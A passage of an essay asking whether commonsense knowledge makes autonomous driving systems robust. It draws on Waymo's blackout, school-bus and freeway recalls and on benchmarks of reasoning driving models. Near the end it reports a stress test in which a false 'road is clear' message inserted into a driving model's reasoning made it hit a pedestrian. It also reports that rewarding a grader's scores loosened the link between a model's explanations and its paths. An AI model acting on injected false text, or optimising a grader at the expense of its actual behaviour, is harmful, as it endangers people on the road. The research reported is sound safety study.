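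Brachman and Levesque could reasonably reply that a human driver who has just crossed five dark intersections does not need anyone's permission at the sixth, because the driver has worked out that the power is off and expects the next lights to be dark too. Waymo's main repair was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross "more decisively". In effect, the company gave the cars the conclusion that a person would have drawn from the first few lights.

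This need not trouble engineers who prefer substitutes for commonsense knowledge. A message that the power is out in a district may well be more reliable than each car's guess, and it requires no understanding of electricity. People who favour general training can point out that any large language model could explain why neighbouring traffic lights fail together. It is unclear whether a model in a robotaxi would use that fact at the sixth dark intersection, and Waymo's account of the blackout does not mention such a model.

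The blackout was also a situation that developers could have listed in advance. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that it "is not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. A citywide outage is rare for any one car on any one day, but a company that plans to operate in San Francisco for years should expect one.

### Why help runs out

A remote-help team can be small because few cars need help at the same time. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, the team gets 100 requests an hour on average. If the requests are independent, the hourly number stays close to that average, with a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of 100). A team that can answer 130 requests an hour will fall short in fewer than one hour in 500.

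A larger fleet needs proportionally less spare capacity. Ten thousand cars would make 1,000 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of about 32, so a team that can answer 1,100 is at least as safe with a 10 percent margin as the smaller fleet's team was with 30 percent. This makes human help look better as a robotaxi company grows.

In a blackout, the requests are no longer independent. Suppose each of the 1,000 cars reaches a dark signal every six minutes and asks for confirmation at one signal in 20. Together they would make 500 requests an hour, but the team can answer only 130 an hour. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 740 cars are stopped in the street and the 260 still moving make 130 requests an hour.

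In a blackout, a team that can answer 1,100 requests an hour would keep 2,200 of 10,000 cars moving, and the other 7,800 would be stuck. The economy of scale that makes the larger fleet cheaper per car to help in normal times also leaves a slightly greater share of it stuck in a blackout, with ten times as many cars in the way.

These numbers are invented, and a real jam could be worse. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helpers may need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A poor method of sorting and assigning requests could also add delays.

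The example suggests that Waymo's repair could work without being perfect. If the cars made a request at one dark signal in 100 instead of one in 20, the team would receive 100 requests an hour and could keep up. The stranded share of the fleet would fall from three quarters to almost none.

But the fix addresses only one cause. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Cars would have good reason to request help with cracked roads, fallen wires and people in the street, and a message about the power supply would not resolve those requests. The mobile network might also fail, and then the cars could not request help.

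This is a stronger argument for common sense in the car than the original story about the stuck light. Remote helpers may have all the common sense a fleet needs on a normal day, but their number is fixed and they depend on a network. In an earthquake, a thousand human drivers can each use their own judgement. Robotaxis with common sense would share this advantage, though not fully, because a thousand cars running the same model may all make the same mistake.

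The other way to prepare is to make waiting less harmful, for example by having the car pull into a side street or parking space before it asks for help, so that it blocks nobody. Smith wants the industry's standard for classifying automation to require something like this. Under that standard, a level 4 system must reach a safe state by itself when it cannot continue, while a level 3 system relies on a person to take over. Smith says level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that just pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. Under a stricter rule, many of the stops during the blackout would count as failures rather than fallbacks.

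### Stopping for a school bus, and then not stopping

A few months before the blackout, Waymo's cars had started making a different mistake around school buses. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Some of Waymo's cars stopped but then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes classify itself as an obstruction and move off to let the bus through. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. The problem arose from its interaction with the new predictions, and Leveson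 blames most accidents on unintended interactions of this sort.

The car had detected the bus and stopped for it, and it also had the rule about school buses. Its mistake was about the intention of the bus driver, who had put out the stop arm to let children cross and was not trying to get past anyone. Waymo's fix, which reached the whole fleet by 17 November 2025, gave staying still for a school bus priority over getting out of the way. This did not require the car to understand the driver's intention.

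Police had issued twelve citations that Waymo linked to this behaviour, and Waymo reported no collisions, but the violations continued. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asks about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented and about the district's request that the cars stay off the road when children travel. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the repair was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). These violations may have had other causes, in which case the new priority rule fixed only one cause of the mistake.

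A recall over floodwater shows the limits of a simpler precaution, slowing down. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but did not stop. Slowing down doesn't help much with deep water, because the danger is in entering it at all. As an interim measure, Waymo narrowed the operating domain by tightening its limits on driving in bad weather and updating its maps.

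### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. The following spring, some of its cars drove into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one such incident on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, where the cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones.

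Twelve of the thirteen entries therefore happened on two days, as one might expect when cars with the same software come to the same roadworks. Statistically, the spring's record is closer to three independent events than to thirteen. Shared software also lets a company that notices the first car's mistake route every other car away from the site within minutes, although seven cars still got in on 18 May.

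Waymo gave two causes. In some cases the car failed to recognise the construction zone. In others it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway and crossed the line of cones to do so. Waymo took its cars off freeways. It improved their recognition of construction zones, changed the weight they give to avoiding other hazards, and made them slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It also gave remote staff more ways to help. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

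The summer's repair was not enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, when cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. If the fleet was still driving as many miles a day as in the spring, eleven incidents in 40 days would be about one every 2 million miles, though the rate per mile of freeway must be higher. Human drivers also stray into closed lanes, but without a figure for how often, we cannot say whether Waymo's cars are worse at this than people.

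### Police cars that were not in a hurry

At about the same time, another Waymo car came upon a *traffic break* on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, highway patrol officers slow down and hold back all traffic behind them so that somebody can clear the road ahead, in this case of debris. They usually do this by weaving a patrol car across the lanes with its lights on.

In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter (2026) describes how the robotaxi edged towards an opening and hesitated, and how officers moved their patrol cars to close the gap. The robotaxi then returned to the line. The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

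This incident supports the view that common sense is necessary more strongly than any of the others. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering a traffic break soon after moving to California, without knowing what it was. Hogan used common sense and stayed behind the patrol car, reasoning that an officer swerving across the road with lights flashing probably did not want to be passed. Hogan had no training on traffic breaks and no rule for them, but responded correctly the first time by using general knowledge about police officers, as premise 4 describes.

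The robotaxi could presumably detect the patrol cars, because it did not hit them. It seems to have treated them as slow vehicles with a gap between them. It lacked an understanding of what the officers were trying to do.

Now that the problem is known, a rule could cover it, such as never passing a police car that is weaving across the lanes. A simpler rule against passing any police car with its lights on would fail, because drivers have to pass patrol cars parked on the shoulder. Hogan lists similar questions, such as what the car should do if the person directing traffic is not a police officer, or if the detour leads onto a freeway, where the car isn't allowed to drive.

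One of Hogan's questions had already come up in a collision reported by Claims Journal. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and in charge. Waymo finished updating its software for such intersections on 6 November and recalled the fleet over the problem two weeks later.

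This incident casts some doubt on the claim that general training already supplies what is needed. Waymo gives reading an officer's gestures as an example of what its vision-language model is for. The model may well have read them correctly, since the car followed the directions at first. But reading a gesture is of limited use if the car stops taking it into account once the officer is out of sight. The car-wash experiments showed a similar gap between having information and using it at the right moment.

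### California steps in

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the DMV cited the Burlingame closure and the traffic break, and called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said in its notice that the earlier restrictions and corrections had not solved the problem, according to *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026).

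Waymo then paused all freeway driving, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over officers directing traffic, and each appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a lasting remedy for the closed lanes, and the interim remedy is to stay off freeways. Waymo will keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and it must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before the ban ends.

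Waymo's crash statistics measure average safety, but the DMV judged the cars by how they behaved in one dangerous kind of situation, without waiting for the average to get worse. There were no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. Waymo's cars apparently went on avoiding people and equipment even where they should not have been, which is what hard limits are supposed to achieve. For the same reason, Hogan doubted that the traffic break would have ended badly. But workers in a closed lane rely on traffic staying out of it, so they may step into the road without looking, and no car can stop instantly.

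### Which repairs last

Two of Waymo's fixes seem to have failed in the same way. Cars entered closed lanes again after the summer update, and they passed school buses after the update the previous autumn. People who think common sense is necessary will recognise this as the qualification problem.

That reading goes a little too far, because regular drivers all encounter closed lanes and school buses, and Waymo's engineers had known about both for months. A system that keeps failing in a familiar kind of situation may just need better perception, better priorities or more training. The traffic break and the hidden officer are better evidence that common sense is necessary, but there is only one well-described case of each, and both could have simple fixes.

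Narrowing the operating domain worked immediately, since a car that never drives on a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But it also reduces service, and passengers in San Francisco have lost their robotaxi rides to the airport for the second time in a year. Narrowing the domain cannot remove every rare situation, because school buses, blackouts and officers directing traffic are all found on ordinary city streets, and a robotaxi company that excluded those streets would have no business left.

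Waymo could measure whether its repairs are catching up with the long tail. It could apply the Good–Turing estimate to each year's incidents to find how often, per mile, new kinds of trouble are likely to appear. If the rate falls steeply from year to year, repairing failures as they arise is working. If it falls more slowly than the fleet grows, the public will see more new kinds of failure each year even as every car becomes safer. Counting by miles would make the estimate too low for failures that many cars share, such as those in the blackout.

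## Whether adding commonsense knowledge makes systems more robust

To measure how much common sense contributes to a robotaxi's safety, researchers need to compare two systems that do the same job and differ only in their general knowledge, and score both on rare cases. A robotaxi's crash record can't show this, because every car in the fleet has the same sensors, training, limits and remote helpers.

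In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, published by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, Gunning (2018) called the lack of common sense perhaps the most significant barrier between narrow AI applications and more general systems. Gunning proposed building software that learns about objects, people and places from experience, as infants do in their first 18 months, and other software that learns by reading the web. Other AI systems could then use the results as a service. Gunning expected this to help them interpret scenes, check whether their actions were reasonable, work with people, and adapt to new tasks without large amounts of training. General pretrained models now do much of what Gunning wanted from these services, so experiments with them are a fair test of these predictions.

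### Why a fair comparison is hard

Suppose a driving system without general pretraining runs over the charged fire hose, and a pretrained one stops. The pretrained system may have stopped because it had learned what fire hoses are for. But pretraining on millions of images may also have made it better at spotting a hose on wet tarmac, which is an improvement in perception. The pretrained system has also learned from far more data and is probably a larger network. Any of these differences could explain the result.

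Researchers can avoid most of these problems by keeping the pretrained model and removing something from it. Many recent driving models are *vision-language-action models*, which are vision-language models that also plan the car's path. Some write out their reasoning before planning, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. Deleting this text doesn't change the model's perception or training data, but it also leaves most of the model's everyday knowledge, which can still influence the path. The comparison therefore measures the value of writing out the reasoning, which may be much less than the value of the knowledge.

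The way researchers score a model matters too. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a path from a recording, but the car never drives it, so a bad plan has no consequences. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the plan.

### A benchmark of rare scenes

A planner can do well on ordinary driving data without general knowledge. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that planners have scored well on nuScenes, a widely used dataset, by extrapolating the car's recent motion and ignoring the camera images.

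Xu and colleagues at Waymo therefore built a benchmark from rare scenes. They report searching 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Software kept 0.1 percent of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, or 0.03 percent overall. The benchmark's 4,021 segments include scenes of a flooded road, a falling scooter and a flock of birds.

For each scene, human raters gave three possible paths a score from 0 to 10. A model's plan gets the score

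s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where s is the raters' score for a path and d is the plan's distance from that path divided by the distance allowed. The model gets the best result from the three paths. At higher speeds, a plan may be up to 1.8 metres to the side of the rated path after five seconds without losing points. A plan 2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 would score 7.7, and one 2.7 metres to the side would score 3.2. Xu and colleagues average the scores at three and five seconds, and raise any result below 4 to 4.

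These are the published results for six early entries.

| System | Uses a language model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |

Using a language model did not guarantee a good score. Swin-Trajectory, a small network that uses three cameras, did slightly better than the benchmark's baseline, a version of Google's Gemini Flash fine-tuned on the same rare scenes. However, the baseline was at a disadvantage because it received all eight camera views squeezed into one image and no earlier frames.

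Poutine's lead is also hard to attribute to general knowledge. Poutine was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for good results, and its reward was the benchmark's own score. AutoVLA's reward was closeness to the recorded path. The entries also differed in their training data, so the table can't show how much any one difference contributed.

### Driving with and without reasoning

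*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model of the same name from the chipmaker NVIDIA and includes a more careful comparison. NVIDIA fine-tuned copies of one small pretrained model on the same driving scenes. Some copies learned to predict only the path, some to name the manoeuvre first, and some to explain the manoeuvre and its cause in words. Each copy proposed six paths for a scene. Its error was the average distance, over the next six seconds, between the human driver's path and the closest of the six.

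| What the model produced | Error in ordinary scenes | Error in difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Manoeuvre, then path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Explanation, then path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Explanations reduced the error by 5 percent in ordinary scenes and 13 percent in difficult ones. This fits Gunning's forecast, which implies that common sense should help most where a system's routines fail. But just naming the manoeuvre produced about half of the improvement in difficult scenes, so some of the benefit may come from settling on a decision before planning the details. Some may also come from extra teaching, because people and other AI models wrote the explanations used in training, which the path-only copies did not get.

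Error in metres is also a rough measure of driving quality in rare scenes, where several paths may be sensible. Among 19 entries to Waymo's benchmark, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relation between this error and the raters' scores.

NVIDIA also ran a closed-loop test on 75 difficult scenes. The model with explanations left the road in 11 percent of them and the path-only model in 17 percent, a difference of four or five scenes. The model with explanations had a close encounter with another road user in 3 percent of scenes, compared with 4 percent for the path-only model, but that difference is well within the margin of error. The average distance between events that were the car's fault was almost the same, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres.

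The car's actions determined where it was and what its cameras showed, but other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. NVIDIA also excluded any event that happened after the car had strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded route. This avoided errors from poor graphics, but it meant that the test could not properly assess a decision to turn round or take another street, which is often the commonsense choice.

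The evidence is weaker for pretraining. *Alpamayo-R1* compares general models with one that had extra training on physical situations, but only by their answers to questions about road scenes. The specialised model scored 66.2 percent and the best general model 62.2. Increasing a model's size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters cut its driving error by 11 percent, but the larger model also had a different vision component, so size may not explain all of the gain. Increasing the driving data from 100,000 to 2 million video segments cut the error by 14 percent, about as much as explanations did in difficult scenes.

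### Turning the reasoning up and down

Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, removed the reasoning from a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, without retraining it. The model plans by starting with a random path and refining it in several steps. At each step, Seo and Joa calculated the refinement with the written reasoning (r) and without it (u), and then applied

u + w × (r − u)

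Setting w to 1 gives the normal model, setting it to 0 removes the reasoning, and setting it to 0.5 halves the reasoning's influence. The experiment tested these settings, and a controller that had learned to choose w at every step, on 300 closed-loop scenes.

| Influence of the reasoning | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 21 |
| Half | 254 | 10 |
| Full (normal model) | 252 | 13 |
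| Adjusted at each step | 262 | 7 |

The normal model did better than the one without reasoning, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a gap of nine scenes about one time in three. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this estimate suggests, because both versions drove the same scenes.

Someone who looked only at the open-loop results would have concluded the opposite, that the reasoning did harm. Without the reasoning, the model's planned paths were 3.3 percent closer to the recorded ones, by a measure that combines several distances. When the reasoning had half its usual influence, they were 10.3 percent closer.

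Alpamayo 1.5 did best when the influence of its reasoning was varied, scoring 8.135 on Waymo's rare scenes, ahead of every published rival. When the influence was held constant, the score on a held-out set of those scenes rose from 8.14 at a quarter of the normal influence to 8.24 at the full amount, then fell to 7.97 at double. The model's reasoning therefore contains useful information, but the normal model doesn't always give it the right weight. Brachman and Levesque made a similar complaint about "fact calculators", which had plenty of knowledge but no good account of when to apply it.

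### Whether the words steer the car

Deleting the reasoning can change a path merely because text is missing where the model usually has some. Researchers can test whether the meaning matters by replacing the text with something false.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They measured how much further each change moved the planned path than a harmless rewording of the same text did. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras. For two models, AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text or replacing it with filler had a much larger effect than changing its meaning. These models' planned paths apparently depended on having some text in that position, but little on its content.

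Alpamayo 1.5 behaved quite differently. Deleting its reasoning moved the path almost no further than rewording it did, but reversing the decision in the text moved the path by an extra 0.64 metres on average, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. A plausible interpretation is that correct reasoning mostly repeats what the rest of the model would have done anyway, while false reasoning can mislead it.

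Even without any interference, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning did not reliably match its planned path. When the reasoning included a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This measure can miss small manoeuvres, since a car that nudges left on a road bending right will still end up on the right. But AutoVLA's reasoning and path agreed in 187 of 202 scenes on another dataset, even though the content of the reasoning had little influence on the path. Both probably followed from the same view of the road.

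*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found even less influence. Inserting instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate into the same scene produced nearly identical paths as long as the model had its camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. Removing the reasoning altogether also left the paths nearly unchanged.

These results limit what the earlier comparisons can show about common sense. If a model drives better after learning to write explanations, but its driving doesn't depend on what they mean, the improvement must come from something else, such as better training of the underlying network. Everyday knowledge from pretraining may still help by shaping the model's path directly.

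### Robots that reason

Experiments on robots in 2026 also found that reasoning can help, and that its form matters. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) tested a model that can look at the image again while it decides what to do. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, it succeeded 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.0 percent for an existing model that couldn't do this, which cut failures by nearly three quarters. But much of this gain could come from seeing better, and the new model was also trained on whole tasks with reinforcement learning.

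*VisualThink-VLA* (2026) trained a robot model to reason in a fixed structure tied to specific kinds of visual evidence, and the model succeeded in 90.5 percent of attempts. Success fell to 82.4 percent with free-form explanations and to 87.3 percent without training on reasoning traces, so the free-form explanations appear to have been worse than none. Neither paper's headline figure separates rare situations from common ones, so these results are weaker evidence about robustness than about average performance.

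### Vetting actions

Gunning expected a commonsense service to monitor other AI systems and catch unreasonable actions, especially in novel situations. The driving monitors described earlier do this to some extent, and NVIDIA tried a related idea while training its driving model, Alpamayo-R1. A general model graded the driving model's explanations against reference answers, and good grades earned rewards.

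The average grade for the model's explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, and close encounters fell from 6.9 to 5.8 percent. But the planned paths became slightly less accurate, and agreement between the explanations and the paths fell from 0.62 to 0.53. NVIDIA then added a simple rule-based reward for agreement, which raised agreement to 0.85 and improved the paths. Adding a penalty for unsafe paths cut close encounters from 6.2 to 3.7 percent. The penalty reduced close encounters more than the general model's grading did, although NVIDIA did not test the penalty alone.

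The language models of 2023 also had difficulty judging whether an action was safe. *CRoW* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 systems on six practical language tasks, including identifying safe and unsafe actions in everyday situations. A model got credit for a situation only if it judged every proposed action correctly. GPT-4 did this in 52 percent of situations, compared with 94 percent for people.

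### Working with people

The other tasks in CRoW, which include translation, conversation and summarising dialogues, relate to Gunning's hope that common sense would help machines communicate. For each task, people made small changes to a good answer so that it contradicted an everyday fact, and the model had to tell the good answers from the altered ones. GPT-4 judged every answer correctly for 45 percent of the contexts, compared with 84 percent for people.

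CRoW also includes one of the most direct tests of adding commonsense knowledge. Annotators had written down an everyday fact that helps answer each example, and Ismayilzada and colleagues tested GPT-4 again with these facts provided.

| GPT-4's method | Without the fact | With the fact | Share of gap to people closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 45.0% | 47.6% | 7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 46.4% | 53.1% | 18% |

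The model's perception and training were the same in both conditions, so the added fact must explain the gain. The gain was small, partly because one fact may not have been enough, but also because GPT-4 often failed to use the fact. It used the fact better when it reasoned step by step.

Without the fact, step-by-step reasoning sometimes lowered scores. On the conversation task, it cut GPT-4's score from 46.5 to 22.8 percent. In one example, annotators had changed a reply to mention getting fired instead of promoted. GPT-4 rejected the reply when it answered directly but accepted it when it reasoned in steps, on the grounds that the speaker might be sarcastic.

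These scores are three years old, and newer models' results on SimpleBench suggest that the gap on CRoW's tasks has narrowed. But recent models still mishandled emergencies in the household-robot test LUDIUS, which is a more practical measure of how well models work with people.

### Adapting to new tasks

The last part of the forecast was that a reusable package of commonsense knowledge would let systems learn new tasks without voluminous special training. An early test of this was discouraging. Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, fine-tuned a language model called RoBERTa on one of five commonsense tests and then tried it on the others. They measured the loss as

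(accuracy on its own test − accuracy after training on another) / accuracy on its own test

A model trained on Cyc-style questions answered 81.1 percent of them correctly. A model trained instead on HellaSwag, a test about what happens next in a scene, answered 35.1 percent of the Cyc-style questions correctly, a relative drop of 57 percent. Across all pairings of training and test sets, the relative drop ranged from 7 to 57 percent.

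Differences in format explain part of this, since the tests offer between two and five possible answers. But one of the missed questions was which of these is usually biggest: an oven, a cargo aircraft, a bicycle, a desk or a bookcase. The model trained on Cyc-style questions got it right, but all four models trained on other tests chose the same wrong answer, so training on a commonsense test had not given them a general sense of how big things are.

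Alpamayo 1.5's result on Waymo's benchmark is much more encouraging. NVIDIA had trained the model for a different vehicle with a different camera arrangement. Seo and Joa used simple rules to convert Waymo's images into the model's input format and to fit its plans to Waymo's vehicle. They didn't retrain the model, and trained only a small controller on Waymo's scenes. The combination still beat systems trained specifically for the task.

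It is less clear that common sense made this possible. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on 80,000 hours of driving data from 25 countries, and Alpamayo 1.5 on more. Rare scenes on Waymo's roads may simply resemble scenes in that data. The forecast was about adapting without so much specialised training, but these models had a great deal of it.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) found that the same model adapted poorly to a standard driving simulator whose graphics were unlike its training images. On an empty suburban road, its reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. The car got stuck and did not finish the route in any of four attempts. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished every time.

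### Delays and new mistakes

The stuck car shows that an invented explanation can cause a failure on a road where a simpler system would have had no reason to stop. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the opposite error by placing a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserting a message that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 normally stopped every time, but with the false message it hit the pedestrian in all four trials. With the pedestrian in the middle of the road, it crashed in three of four. The message had no effect when there was a stopped car in the lane, apparently because the car was too obvious to ignore. The unfamiliar graphics probably made the model rely more on text than it would on real roads, so these crash rates are more like an upper limit.

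Although ORION had trained in this simulator, it described nonexistent objects more often than the Alpamayo models did. When a pedestrian stood in its lane more than 10 metres ahead, 60 to 72 percent of its descriptions included something that did not exist, compared with 18 to 21 percent for the Alpamayo models. In a sample of 126 outputs, 14 percent contradicted themselves. These errors may have mattered less than the rates suggest, because the meaning of ORION's text had little effect on its driving. When a text slowed the car, the same words in shuffled order slowed it just as much, and repeating the word "depicts" slowed it more.

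Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. When a model acts on its reasoning, the text shows people why it acted, but mistakes in the text can cause crashes. A model that ignores its reasoning avoids this danger, but its explanations are worthless.

Reasoning also takes time. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, including 70 to generate its explanation. At 67 miles an hour, a car travels about 2 metres in those 70 milliseconds. NVIDIA measured this with an explanation of 40 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and a longer one would take more time. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) reports delays of 1.31 to 9.31 seconds for different versions of AutoVLA. At that speed, the car would travel 39 metres during the shortest delay and 279 metres during the longest.

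Longer reasoning doesn't always improve the plan. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites two earlier projects in which written reasoning made planning worse in some scenarios. One of them, AdaThinkDrive, reasons in words only when it classifies a scene as needing it. This saves time but depends on the system recognising those scenes.

A small increase in the failure rate in ordinary driving can cancel a large benefit in rare situations. Suppose a car meets ten million scenes, of which 0.03 percent are rare, the same share as in Waymo's search. If the car mishandles one in ten of the rare scenes and one in 10,000 of the rest, it has 300 failures in rare scenes and about 1,000 in ordinary ones. Adding general knowledge might halve the failures in rare scenes, preventing 150. But a 15 percent increase in ordinary failures would add 150 and cancel the gain. A benchmark made only of rare scenes would not show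 the increase, and a test on ordinary roads would need several million scenes to detect it reliably.

### Why a gain does not prove necessity

The best evidence that adding general knowledge helps shows modest gains: better paths in NVIDIA's difficult scenes, fewer departures from the road, and a few more correct answers from GPT-4 when it was given the relevant fact. Even much larger gains would not settle whether common sense is necessary, because that depends on the standard a system has to meet and whether it could meet that standard another way.

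Suppose the standard allows a car to mishandle 1 percent of rare scenes. If commonsense knowledge lowers the rate from 10 to 5 percent, it helps a great deal, but the car still isn't robust. If it lowers the rate from 0.8 to 0.4 percent, it also helps, but the car was already robust. If it lowers the rate from 3 to 0.5 percent, it makes the car robust, but more driving data, a penalty for unsafe paths or a smaller operating domain might have done so too. To support the claim that commonsense knowledge is necessary in practice, researchers would have to give a capable team the same money and time to improve the car by every other means, and find that the car still fell short.

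Finding no gain would be equally inconclusive in most of these experiments. A model that drives just as well after researchers delete its reasoning still has whatever it learned from general pretraining. A stronger test would compare it with a model of the same size and design trained only on driving video, with enough extra video to make up for the missing pretraining. If that model handled the fire hose, the parade and the traffic break as well as the pretrained one, without having practised them, that would be strong evidence against the claim that cars need general pretraining. Even then, someone could argue that the model had learned common sense from the video.
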